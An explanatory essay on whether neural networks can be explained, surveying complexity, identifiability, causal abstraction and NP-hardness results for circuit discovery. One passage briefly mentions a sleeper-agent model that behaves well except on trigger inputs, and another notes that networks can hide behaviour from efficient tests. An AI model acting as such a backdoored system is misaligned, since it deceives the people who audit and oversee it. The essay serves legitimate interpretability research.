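In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi state the first assumption as an explicit conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people could understand everything important about how a suitable intelligent system behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak version is that they could understand most of what is important. A system is suitable if it belongs to some "explanatory complexity class", which the paper leaves undefined.

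They say the explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and shouldn't depend on the number of inputs. This still allows long explanations. If the length grew with the square root of the number of weights, explaining a model with a trillion weights would take a million statements, enough to fill a shelf of books.

Explanatory optimism is weaker than the hope that large networks and people end up with the same concepts. Suppose a network that reads medical scans sorts tumours by a texture that no doctor has named. Doctors don't share that concept, but they might still learn to see the texture from a good set of examples. The texture would count against explanatory optimism only if it were an "alien concept", one that matters to the network's computation but that no explanation could convey to a person. Researchers can measure how far networks and people share concepts.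 It is much harder to test whether people could learn a concept, because one failed explanation doesn't show that every other explanation would fail.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no arguments for the conjecture. They say interpretability research can't succeed unless at least the weak version is true, which gives researchers a reason to hope for it but isn't evidence that it holds. They do suggest an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so any sufficiently capable mind may be able to understand any other. But simulating something is different from understanding it. A person could in principle do a network's arithmetic by hand. If the model used a trillion weights per token, producing one token would take about 32,000 years at one multiplication per second, and the person still wouldn't know why the model produced that token.

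Ayonrinde and Jaburi's observation that networks generalise is a better reason for optimism. A network that does well on examples it has never seen must have picked up some regularity, which makes a shorter description possible. This suggests that networks are compressible to some degree. It doesn't show that the compressed version would be small or readable, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that a zip file may be no easier to understand than the original.

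### Fitting a terabyte into a paragraph

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue the opposite in AI Frontiers. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph captured the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably replace the model with a vastly smaller one. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough for a program to recognise pedestrians, people would have solved the problem long ago.

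This is a good argument that a complete explanation can't fit in one paragraph. A model that can recite thousands of facts has to store them, and a paragraph is too short to list them all. But the size of the file reflects both what a model knows and how it works. "Find the country in the question, retrieve its capital and copy it to the output" would, if true, explain the answers to about 200 questions, and it would be no longer if the model also learned the capitals of a thousand provinces. The file may also contain a lot of redundancy. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

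People understand large software such as the Linux kernel part by part, as questions come up. An engineer who wants to know why a printer driver crashes reads the driver and short descriptions of the functions it calls, and ignores the rest. The length of each answer therefore matters, rather than their total length. Attribution graphs are a step towards this kind of understanding for language models, since each one covers a single prompt.

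On-demand explanation works for software because programmers divide it into parts that mostly don't depend on one another's internal details. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, as the tangled skull network shows. If explaining one feature of a language model meant explaining thousands of others that share its neurons, the explanation wouldn't be short. Even in well-organised code, reading on demand is better for finding out why something happened than for showing that something can never happen, because the exception may be in a line that nobody read.

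Hendrycks and Hiscott's other objection is also based on exceptions. They argue that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right. A short explanation will tend to omit those cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

A more general form of the objection is that the more complex a system is, the more complex any faithful explanation of it has to be, until the explanation is useless. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies with the comparison to biology and adds that networks should be easier to explain because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. But good access to a system doesn't guarantee that a short explanation exists. A researcher could have perfect access to a table of a million coin flips and never find a description much shorter than the table.

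### What a much shorter explanation must get wrong

Algorithmic information theory makes the coin-flip example precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as f for every input. A function that always outputs "no" has a very small K. A table of a million coin flips has a K of about a million, because the shortest program is essentially the table.

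Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies this to explanations. The model is a function f, and an explanation is another function g that takes the same inputs and tries to give the same outputs. It counts as interpretable if K(g) is no more than some limit k, which stands for how much a person can take in. Rao then proves that

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

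where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is short. Suppose g agreed with f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also be a program for f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g). But K(g) is smaller than K(f) by assumption, so the two functions must disagree somewhere.

This is nearly true by definition, and its consequences for a real network depend on how large K(f) is. K(f) can be much smaller than the file of weights. A network that has learned to add hours on a clock face computes a function that a one-line program could compute, however many weights the network has, so the theorem does not prevent us from predicting it exactly. A large language model has memorised so much that its K must be large. Nobody knows how large, because no procedure can calculate K in general.

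Even when K(f) is large, the theorem implies only that a shorter description must give at least one wrong answer. For example, a model might take whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575 and answer "yes" to even numbers and "no" to odd ones, except for ten randomly chosen numbers, where it gives the opposite answer. An exact description needs the rule and a list of the ten exceptions, which takes up to 200 bits at 20 bits each. The rule alone, "yes if even", is much shorter and is wrong on only about 0.001% of inputs.

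Rao also proves that the explanation's worst error is at least the smallest possible difference between a correct output and an incorrect one. If the outputs are numbers in steps of 0.001, this minimum may be only 0.001, no matter how much simpler the explanation is than the model. This undermines the paper's most ambitious conclusion, that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. Rao argues that the error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity grows, but the minimum doesn't grow with that gap. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short explanation of a very complex model that is wrong by a tiny amount, or wrong very rarely.

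Short explanations do much worse on functions with no pattern. Suppose a coin flip decides the answer for each of the same 1,048,576 inputs. An explanation of 100,000 bits is about a tenth as long as the full table, and there are fewer than 2 to the power of 100,001 explanations of that length or shorter. By Rao's method of counting, the chance that any particular one is right on at least three quarters of the inputs is less than 1 in 2 to the power of 189,000, so it is practically certain that every one of them is wrong on more than a quarter. A network that generalises can't be patternless throughout, although the part that stores arbitrary facts, such as phone numbers, might be.

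Most functions that people want to explain are somewhere in between. If a function's output changes only gradually, we can describe it by dividing the input space into small boxes and stating one value per box. With ten divisions along each side, that takes 100 boxes for two input variables and 10 billion for ten. Rao concludes that explanations grow exponentially with the number of input variables. This can only be true of the hardest gradual functions, because a function that always outputs 3 also counts as gradual and has a very short explanation.

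Rao gives two reasons why explanations may be shorter in practice. First, if the real inputs all lie near a ten-dimensional surface in a thousand-dimensional space, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000. Second, an explanation can be much shorter if it only has to work near one input. If the output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, a single number, such as 0.7, approximates the output well enough for every input within a distance of 0.05, but it hardly explains anything.

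Rao's definition compares only outputs, so the false description of the XOR sum network would count as perfect on the four training inputs. The theorem therefore limits how well a short description can predict every output, but it doesn't rule out a short and faithful description of the main mechanism.

It also leaves open whether the errors matter. "This model is well behaved" may be wrong about a sleeper agent only on the tiny fraction of inputs that contain the trigger, but those are the inputs worth knowing about. Adding "unless the prompt contains the trigger" would take only a few words. So a short explanation can't include every exception, but it might include every exception that people care about, if they can find them. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has suggested that most of a network's features may be too rare for researchers to detect.

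Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes Olah on this and adds the scientist Stephen Wolfram's argument about computational irreducibility. Some systems follow simple rules but have no shortcuts, so the only way to find out what they will do is to go through every step. Wolfram thinks that successful networks rely on such processes, and that forcing networks to be understandable would make them much less capable. This is a conjecture about trained networks, and its practical consequences are easy to overstate. A researcher can find out what a network will do on a particular input without a shortcut, by running it. A system with no shortcut for its details may also have a good one for its broad behaviour. Meteorologists, for example, forecast the weather without tracking every molecule of air.

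### Different factors behind the same data

If a short explanation exists, there may be several that fit equally well. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the rules for judging it leave only one candidate. A well-known theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, by Francesco Locatello and colleagues (2019), shows how badly identifiability can fail. It concerns attempts to recover the separate factors behind unlabelled data, such as the age and expression behind photographs of faces.

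Suppose the photographs differ in two ways only, the person's age z₁ and how broadly they smile z₂. Both are on a scale where 0 is average, both follow the normal distribution (the Gaussian bell curve) with a variance of 1, and they are independent. The probability density of a photograph is then

p = (1/2π)·exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

Now rotate the two axes by 45 degrees to get two new factors:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

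| Photograph | Age z₁ | Smile z₂ | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, broad smile | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Older, faint smile | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Younger, broad smile | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Younger, faint smile | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Squaring and adding gives u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², so the density formula is the same with u in place of z, and the new factors are also independent and normal. If one program draws faces from age and smile, a second can draw them from u₁ and u₂ by first converting these back to age and smile. Both programs produce the same photographs equally often, so no number of unlabelled photographs can show which pair of factors is the real one.

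The normal distribution is convenient here because it looks the same from every angle. If age and smile were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the data would fill a square, and rotating the factors would turn it into a diamond. But the theorem covers such cases too. We can stretch each factor unevenly until it follows a normal distribution, rotate the factors, and then undo the stretching. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, but each depends on both age and smile. Any set of two or more independent factors with smooth distributions has infinitely many alternatives of this kind.

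Extra information can single out one description. Photographs of one person at 20 and at 60, with the same expression, would show which direction is age. An assumption can also do this, and sparse autoencoders assume that few factors are active on any one input. With two factors, if most inputs have only one that isn't zero, the data form a cross along the two axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would make both factors nonzero on those inputs, so the sparsest description uses the original axes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Locatello and colleagues to argue that the researcher brings this assumption to the data. The assumption may well be correct, but the theorem means that it can't be derived from activations alone.

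The theorem has less bearing on whether people can understand a network. A network that used u₁ would be using the concept "older and less smiling", which is odd but not hard to understand. Researchers can also intervene on a network, so they aren't limited to data of this kind.

### What a language model's probabilities determine

Identifiability results are more encouraging for the last step of a language model. *All or None* (2024) describes a next-token predictor as a pair of functions. One, f, turns the text so far into a list of d numbers, and the other, g, gives every token in the vocabulary its own list of d numbers. In the usual design, the probability of token y after text x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Comparing y with some fixed reference token r gives

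log p(y | x) − log p(r | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(r))

Suppose a second model, with functions f′ and g′ and the same d, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text. The right-hand side must then be equal in the two models for every token. If there are d tokens for which the differences g(y) − g(r) point in d independent directions, and the same is true of g′, this is a set of d equations that anyone can solve for f(x). The solution is

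f(x) = A f′(x)

where A is one fixed, invertible matrix that works for every text. So the two models' final representations can differ only in the way that the elephant networks differed from ordinary ones, by a matrix that a later step cancels out.

A linear probe can be carried over between models that differ in this way. If the weights w detect French in the first model, then w·f(x) = (Aᵀw)·f′(x), where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, so the weights Aᵀw detect French equally well in the second. Individual neurons need not match, because A can mix them, and distances need not match, because A can stretch some directions more than others. Results of this kind go back to Roeder and colleagues. *All or None* extends them by describing how predictors with the same probabilities are related even when their lists have different lengths, as is usual with two real models.

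The result applies only if the two models give exactly the same probabilities for every text. Nearly equal probabilities may not be enough, because if the tokens' lists differ by only 0.001 along some direction, moving f(x) by 100 in that direction changes the log-probabilities by only 0.1 relative to one another. Two models trained separately won't match exactly, just as the sum and difference networks gave different outputs for the input (0, 0). The result also covers only the final representation, from which the model calculates its probabilities, and not the layers that produced it.

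### Causal abstraction

For the middle layers, researchers have the evidence of interventions. Causal abstraction is a theory of what interventions have to show before anyone can conclude that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition in roughly this form:

τ(state of the network after intervention i) = state of the algorithm after intervention ω(i)

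Here τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm's variables should end up with the same values whether a researcher changes the network and then translates the result, or translates first and makes the matching change in the algorithm.

Their main example is a task that psychologists give to children and apes. It presents two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm first works out B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair does, and then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. A simplified version of their hand-built network, with each object written as 0 or 1, has four hidden neurons:

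- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- output = |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄|, where 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no"

The translation sets B₁ to "match" when h₁ and h₂ are equal and to "differ" when they aren't, and it sets B₂ the same way from h₃ and h₄. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is 1, or "no". If we copy in h₁ and h₂ from a run on (1, 0, 0, 1), where they are 1 and 0, the output becomes |1 + 0 − 0 − 1| = 0, or "yes". In the algorithm, switching B₁ from "match" to "differ" also changes the answer to "yes". The network implements the algorithm if their answers agree after every such swap.

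Networks that learn the task by gradient descent are less tidy. Geiger and colleagues describe one in which researchers failed to find any group of neurons that played the part of B₁. After they rotated the coordinates of the hidden layer, however, the variables appeared. A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation automatically:

1. Run the network on two inputs and rotate the hidden activations of both runs.
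2. Copy a few of the rotated coordinates from one run into the other.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the network's answer moves closer to the one the algorithm gives after the same swap.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on new inputs for which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

### When almost any algorithm fits

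Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the translation to be as simple as a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow any reversible translation of each layer, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can
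- no layer ever has the same activations for two different inputs
- at every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the translation can work like an enormous lookup table. Every input produces distinct activations in a layer, so the table can map those activations to the values the algorithm would have at that point. After a swap, the same table used in reverse has to provide activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. Such activations exist by assumption, so the translation ends up doing the computation that the network is supposed to do.

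The theorem doesn't always apply to a network that discards information. In the sum network for XOR, both hidden neurons are 0 for (−1, +1) and for (+1, −1). No translation of that layer can recover the first input, so an algorithm that stores the first input there doesn't fit. Sutter and colleagues think this exception rarely applies to large networks. They prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct, if its arithmetic is exact.

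Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. On the task with two pairs, rotations worked worse in a trained network's third layer than in earlier ones, as in previous research. A more flexible, nonlinear translation was almost perfect in every layer, so the apparent finding about where the network stores its variables disappeared. Even with random, untrained weights, the score exceeded 80%.

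The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on naming who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana. The candidate algorithm tracks the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear translation, it fitted untrained models perfectly at every size the researchers tried, though these models can't do the task at all.

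In the task with pairs, one algorithm, which stores the first object, did not fit and scored about 50% with every kind of translation. The researchers suspect that their nonlinear translation was too small to make it fit. The theorem proves only that a suitable translation exists, and finding one from limited data may be impossible in practice.

These results are a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that each network has a single ideal explanation. They argue that if an explanation predicts what happens at each layer and holds up under interventions, it would be a miracle if the explanation weren't at least approximately right. But a flexible enough translation can make even an untrained network pass this test perfectly, so an explanation can pass without being approximately right.

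### Which translations to allow

Neither side really disputes that researchers must restrict the translation. Geiger and colleagues define what it means to implement an algorithm relative to a chosen class of translations, and Sutter and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise if the translation has to be linear. The largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested began to learn the mango task after about 3,000 training steps. Linear translations scored nearly perfectly only once the model had finished training, while the most complex nonlinear translation scored almost perfectly throughout training. Therefore, only the linear result was evidence about what the model had learned.

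But a linear translation is appropriate only if networks encode information linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention an exception in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. These networks learned to repeat a sequence by encoding each symbol in the direction of their activations and its position in the size of those activations. As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a variable of an algorithm had been found to need a nonlinear translation. This gives some support to the restriction, but most of this research assumes linearity from the start and so wouldn't find exceptions. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a researcher who allows only linear translations may wrongly conclude that the variable isn't there.

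Another option is to count the translation as part of the explanation. A one-line algorithm that needs a lookup table with millions of entries would then count as a long explanation and rank below simpler ones. Researchers have tried similar penalties for complex probes, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never agreed on how to weigh a probe's complexity against its accuracy. A penalty on length also wouldn't guarantee a unique explanation, since two different algorithms can be equally short and need equally simple translations.

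## How hard is it to find and check an explanation?

Even if a network has a short and faithful explanation, somebody still has to find it. The obvious way to find a circuit is to try every subset of the network's parts. With 20 parts there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, which a computer that tests a billion per second can check in about a millisecond. With 1,000 parts there are about 10³⁰¹ subsets, which would take the same computer more than 10²⁸⁴ years. Knowing that the circuit has only ten parts reduces the number of candidates to about 2.6 × 10²³, which would still take about eight million years.

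Complexity theorists, who study how much work problems require, have answers to whether a better method could always succeed for several kinds of explanation.

### What "NP-hard" means

Complexity theorists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n. For n = 1,000, a method that takes n² steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹, too many for any computer to carry out.

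NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check fast. One example is whether a huge sudoku has a solution, since a completed grid is easy to check even when it is hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method. The hardness results below depend on this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, or on similar ones.

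Problems about networks can also be coNP-complete, #P-complete or Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In a coNP-complete problem, a "no" answer has easily checked evidence, such as one input for which a claim fails. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem combines "is there" with "for every", as in "is there a small circuit that gives the right answer on every input?" Even checking a proposed circuit is hard, and theorists believe these problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

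All these labels describe the worst case. A problem can be NP-hard even if a fast method works on nearly every example that comes up in practice. Theorists sometimes prove that a problem is inapproximable, which means no fast method can guarantee an answer even close to the best one.

### Which inputs were enough?

One simple kind of explanation is a small set of inputs that is enough to settle a decision. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) call a set of inputs relevant if fixing their values and randomizing the rest leaves the output unchanged with probability at least δ. One of their example functions outputs "yes" if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 0. On the input (1, 1, 1), fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees a "yes". Fixing only x₁ gives "yes" for three of the four settings of x₂ and x₃, so x₁ alone is enough if δ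 is 0.75 but not if δ is 0.9.

For functions with many inputs, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether some set of at most k inputs is enough is complete for the class NP^PP, for any δ from 0.5 up to but not including 1. This class combines the difficulty of searching through many sets with the difficulty of computing the exact probability for each one, which may require counting an enormous number of cases.

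Random sampling avoids the counting. Trying 220 random settings is enough to tell a set with a probability of at least 0.9 from one with a probability below 0.8, with at most a one-in-three chance of error. Repeating the test makes errors rarer. Finding a small set remains hard. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of inputs and α is any number between 0 and 1. With 10,000 inputs and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000. Returning all 10,000 inputs explains nothing, yet that set is at most 10,000 times the size of the smallest, so the theorem rules out almost any useful guarantee about size.

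These theorems are about logical formulas, but ReLU networks can reproduce any such formula. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines similar questions for three kinds of model: decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees; perceptrons, which are single neurons with a yes-or-no output; and multilayer ReLU networks.

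| Question about one decision | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could changing at most k inputs flip the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Are some k inputs enough to guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this particular set of inputs enough? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in missing inputs give "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

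Explanations for perceptrons are mostly easy to find and check because each input affects the score separately. Suppose a perceptron answers "yes" when its score, 5x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 4, is positive, and all three inputs are 1. Then x₁ alone explains the answer, because the score stays positive even if the other two inputs drop to 0. Ranking the inputs by weight is enough to find this explanation. In a multilayer network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so ranking inputs one by one can pick the wrong ones.

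The table supports the common view that neural networks are harder to explain than simpler models, but it is a poor measure of what people can read. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually consider readable, but fast for a perceptron with a million inputs, which nobody could read. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one. They also show that, under a further conjecture and with limits on the precision of the weights, the question about flipping the answer is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

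### Finding a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the parts inside a network rather than its inputs. They use multilayer ReLU networks and treat each neuron as a separate part.

| Question about the network | For particular inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Do some u neurons reproduce the answer by themselves? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
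| Does deleting some u neurons change the answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does patching some k neurons carry an answer over from another run? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the answer survive the deletion of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit reproduces the answer and has at least one neuron it can't lose? | fast | open |
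| Which neurons respond to everything in one list of inputs and nothing in another? | fast | open |

The difference between the columns matters in practice because researchers usually test a circuit on the particular inputs in a data set and then hope that it holds in general. Adolfi and colleagues think some circuits look faithful in tests but fail elsewhere partly because the general question is harder to answer.

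A program can translate any NP-complete problem into a question about whether some setting of variables makes a logical formula true, and engineers have built solvers for such questions that often work well. These solvers could help find sufficient circuits for particular inputs, but this approach isn't available for the Σ₂ᵖ-complete version of the problem.

The circuit with one indispensable neuron is a useful compromise. One way to find it is to delete neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit gives the right answer but fails without that neuron. This takes at most 1,000 runs for a network with 1,000 neurons, but the circuit may include hundreds of other neurons it doesn't need. Automatic circuit discovery, which removes connections with little effect, works in much the same way. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to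 finding such circuits but unlikely to find the smallest ones reliably.

Testing whether an answer survives deletions is also manageable if the chosen group is small. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, no matter how large the rest of the network is.

### Why small circuits are hard to find

Some hard problems become easy when one quantity is small. Suppose a town wants to place k guards at crossroads so that every street has a guard at one end or both. According to Barceló and colleagues, the number of steps needed is roughly 2ᵏ times the size of the map, so ten guards and a map of size one million take about a billion steps. Theorists believe that no similar method exists for finding k people who are all friends with one another, so a small k would not keep the number of steps manageable as the group grows.

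Finding a small sufficient circuit is hard in the same way as the problem about friends. Adolfi and colleagues prove that it stays hard even if the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights and biases, and the circuit is small. Their proof is a reduction, a method for turning any case of the problem about friends into a problem about circuits.

For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are all friends, and Cal is also friends with Dee. To ask whether there is a group of three mutual friends, build this network:

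1. One input neuron, with the value 1, feeds a neuron for each of the four people, so all of these have an activation of 1.
2. Each of the four friendships has a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the activations of the two friends. It outputs 1 if both friends' neurons are present and 0 if either is missing.
3. The output neuron adds up the friendship neurons, subtracts 2, and answers "yes" if the result is positive.

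The whole network has ten neurons and outputs "yes". The task is to find a circuit of at most eight neurons that also outputs "yes". It must contain the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three friendship neurons, which leaves room for at most three people. Three friendships among three people make a group of mutual friends, and Ann, Ben and Cal are such a group. If the town had no such group, any three friendships would involve at least four people, and the circuit would need at least nine neurons.

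The same recipe works for any group size k, with a limit of k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits would also quickly find groups of mutual friends, and finding such groups is NP-hard. The network has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1, however many people there are. Only the number of neurons per layer grows, so making networks shallower doesn't remove the difficulty.

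Finding a circuit close to the smallest is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no fast method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit, or within whatever percentage of its size the researcher chooses. These results alone don't rule out a fast method that always comes within a factor of two. Counting the sufficient circuits is hard as well, so researchers can't easily find out whether there are so many that a rough search would find one.

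Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, warn that complete access to a network may be less useful than it seems. Their theorems assume that the researcher knows every weight and can run any experiment, and the search for an explanation is still hard.

### Showing that something doesn't matter

An explanation that names three important inputs also implies that the others can be ignored. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines how hard it is to establish this for a system whose behaviour is fixed. An input is unnecessary if the remaining inputs are enough to determine the decision. One pair of cases that agree on the remaining inputs but require different decisions refutes the claim that an input is unnecessary. Confirming the claim means ruling out every such pair. For a system described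 by a compact logical circuit, this is coNP-complete, even when checking a single input with only two possible decisions. If some combinations of inputs can never occur, there may be several sets of inputs that could be kept, and deciding whether one exists within a size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Simas also gives a case where the check is feasible. A program that recognises digits takes in sixteen image blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven blocks are enough to reproduce all its decisions on 510 held-out images, but fifteen are needed across all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. Because the program is a decision tree, this could be established without running it on every input. Each leaf of the tree covers a set of inputs with the same decision, so it is enough to compare the leaves with one another. The check was fast because the program's structure was known, and finding such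 structure in a system that doesn't display it takes extra work.

### Problems that no algorithm can solve

NP-hard problems can take too long to solve. Some other problems can't be solved by any general method, however long the computer runs. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about properties of what a program computes, such as whether it outputs the word *yes* for at least one input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, which are often easy to check.

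An algorithm can in principle determine what an ordinary trained network does, because the network performs a fixed number of steps for each input and then stops. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it depends on including programs that may run forever. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the algorithm can try them all, although this is useless in practice. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ versions. Even if the pixels could take any value within a range, a network of n ReLU neurons would have at most 2ⁿ patterns of neurons being on or off, and within each pattern the network is a linear formula that an algorithm can analyse. Rice's theorem could apply to a network that runs in a loop with unlimited memory, but real computers don't have unlimited memory.

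Exact real numbers cause a different problem. In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) consider algorithms that receive a real number as a series of increasingly accurate approximations. Suppose such an algorithm must answer "yes" if x is at least 0 and "no" otherwise. If x is exactly 0, approximations such as −0.001 and −0.0001 never rule out a slightly negative x, so the algorithm can never safely answer. Boche and colleagues prove that a classifier is computable only if, for each class, some procedure eventually confirms every member. Most ways of dividing up the real numbers fail this condition.

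Boche and colleagues also prove that no training algorithm can exactly recover every real-valued network from examples of its behaviour, and that no algorithm can always predict when an approximation to an uncomputable problem will fail. Allowing a small error avoids some of the limits on training. Quantisation, which replaces real numbers with a finite set of values, avoids the limits on classification and training in the versions they study. But an algorithm that sees only approximations to 0.5 can't tell whether to round up or down, so Boche and colleagues warn that no algorithm can always determine which rounded values faithfully represent the original problem.

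These results are about solving and learning tasks, and apply only indirectly to explaining a network. A network on a real computer has finite precision, so for a finished model the limits that matter are on computing time.

### Trained networks may be easier than the worst ones

The friendship network was deliberately wired so that finding its smallest circuit would be hard. The best reply to the hardness theorems is that gradient descent has no reason to produce anything like it. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that, under cryptographic assumptions, some networks can hold behaviour that no efficient test finds. But it argues that trained networks are special because they have to be learnable, which means that training reached them through small improvements. A combination lock gives no sign that a guess is close, so small improvements are a poor way to discover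 the combination. A procedure that gradient descent can learn probably has parts that are useful before the whole is finished, and a researcher may be able to find those parts too.

Ordinary software is a good precedent. Engineers prove important facts about particular programs, including operating-system code, even though Rice's theorem rules out a method that settles the behaviour of every program. They can do this because people wrote those programs with a structure that a proof can follow. Similarly, Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis covers the worst case and that people regularly solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. Their companion paper describes an approximate method that found small relevant sets better than widely used alternatives on several image tasks.

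The essay also draws an analogy with physics. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking its crystals, because the small-scale details affect the large scale only through a few quantities such as heat and strain. If the same is true of a language model, researchers could check each token for a handful of high-level behaviours, such as deception, and ignore most of the neurons. The essay presents this story as plausible but doesn't rate any of its stories as more than 50% likely.

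Adolfi and colleagues agree that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Different circuit-finding methods often disagree, and many of the circuits they find are unfaithful. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, since the methods could be bad even if the circuits are easy to find. Redundancy could make the search easier by providing many sufficient circuits, but then there would be several competing explanations.

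Considering only realistic inputs is a different restriction from considering only trained networks, and it can make an explanation harder to find. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. An algorithm can quickly find a set of pixels that guarantees the decision and from which no pixel can be dropped. But the guarantee also covers images of cats and random noise. To exclude these, the researcher needs a second model that recognises realistic images, and the explanation must then take both models into account. If the second model is a neural network, finding such a set of pixels becomes NP-hard.

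### What would turn the reply into a guarantee

The reply gives a reason to expect that trained networks are easier to explain than the worst ones, but a guarantee would first require a precise definition of the structure that helps. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons is made of 50 modules of 20 neurons each, and researchers can study each module separately. They would then have to test 50 × 2²⁰ circuits, or about 52 million, instead of about 10³⁰¹. Saying that the network is "fairly modular" isn't precise enough for a proof, because this method works only if the modules affect one another through a few known connections.

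The next step would be to prove that a certain training recipe produces this structure with, say, 99.9% probability. The theorem would have to hold for realistic data and for networks as large as those companies use, and it wouldn't cover a network whose weights someone had edited after training. A fast test for the structure in a finished network would avoid both problems because it wouldn't depend on how the structure arose.

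Finally, someone would have to prove that a fast method finds a short explanation of every network with this structure, and that checking the explanation is also fast. The proof would have to limit how often, and on which inputs, the explanation can be wrong. Researchers can attempt parts of this for particular networks without a theory of training. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

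## Guarantees proved for particular networks

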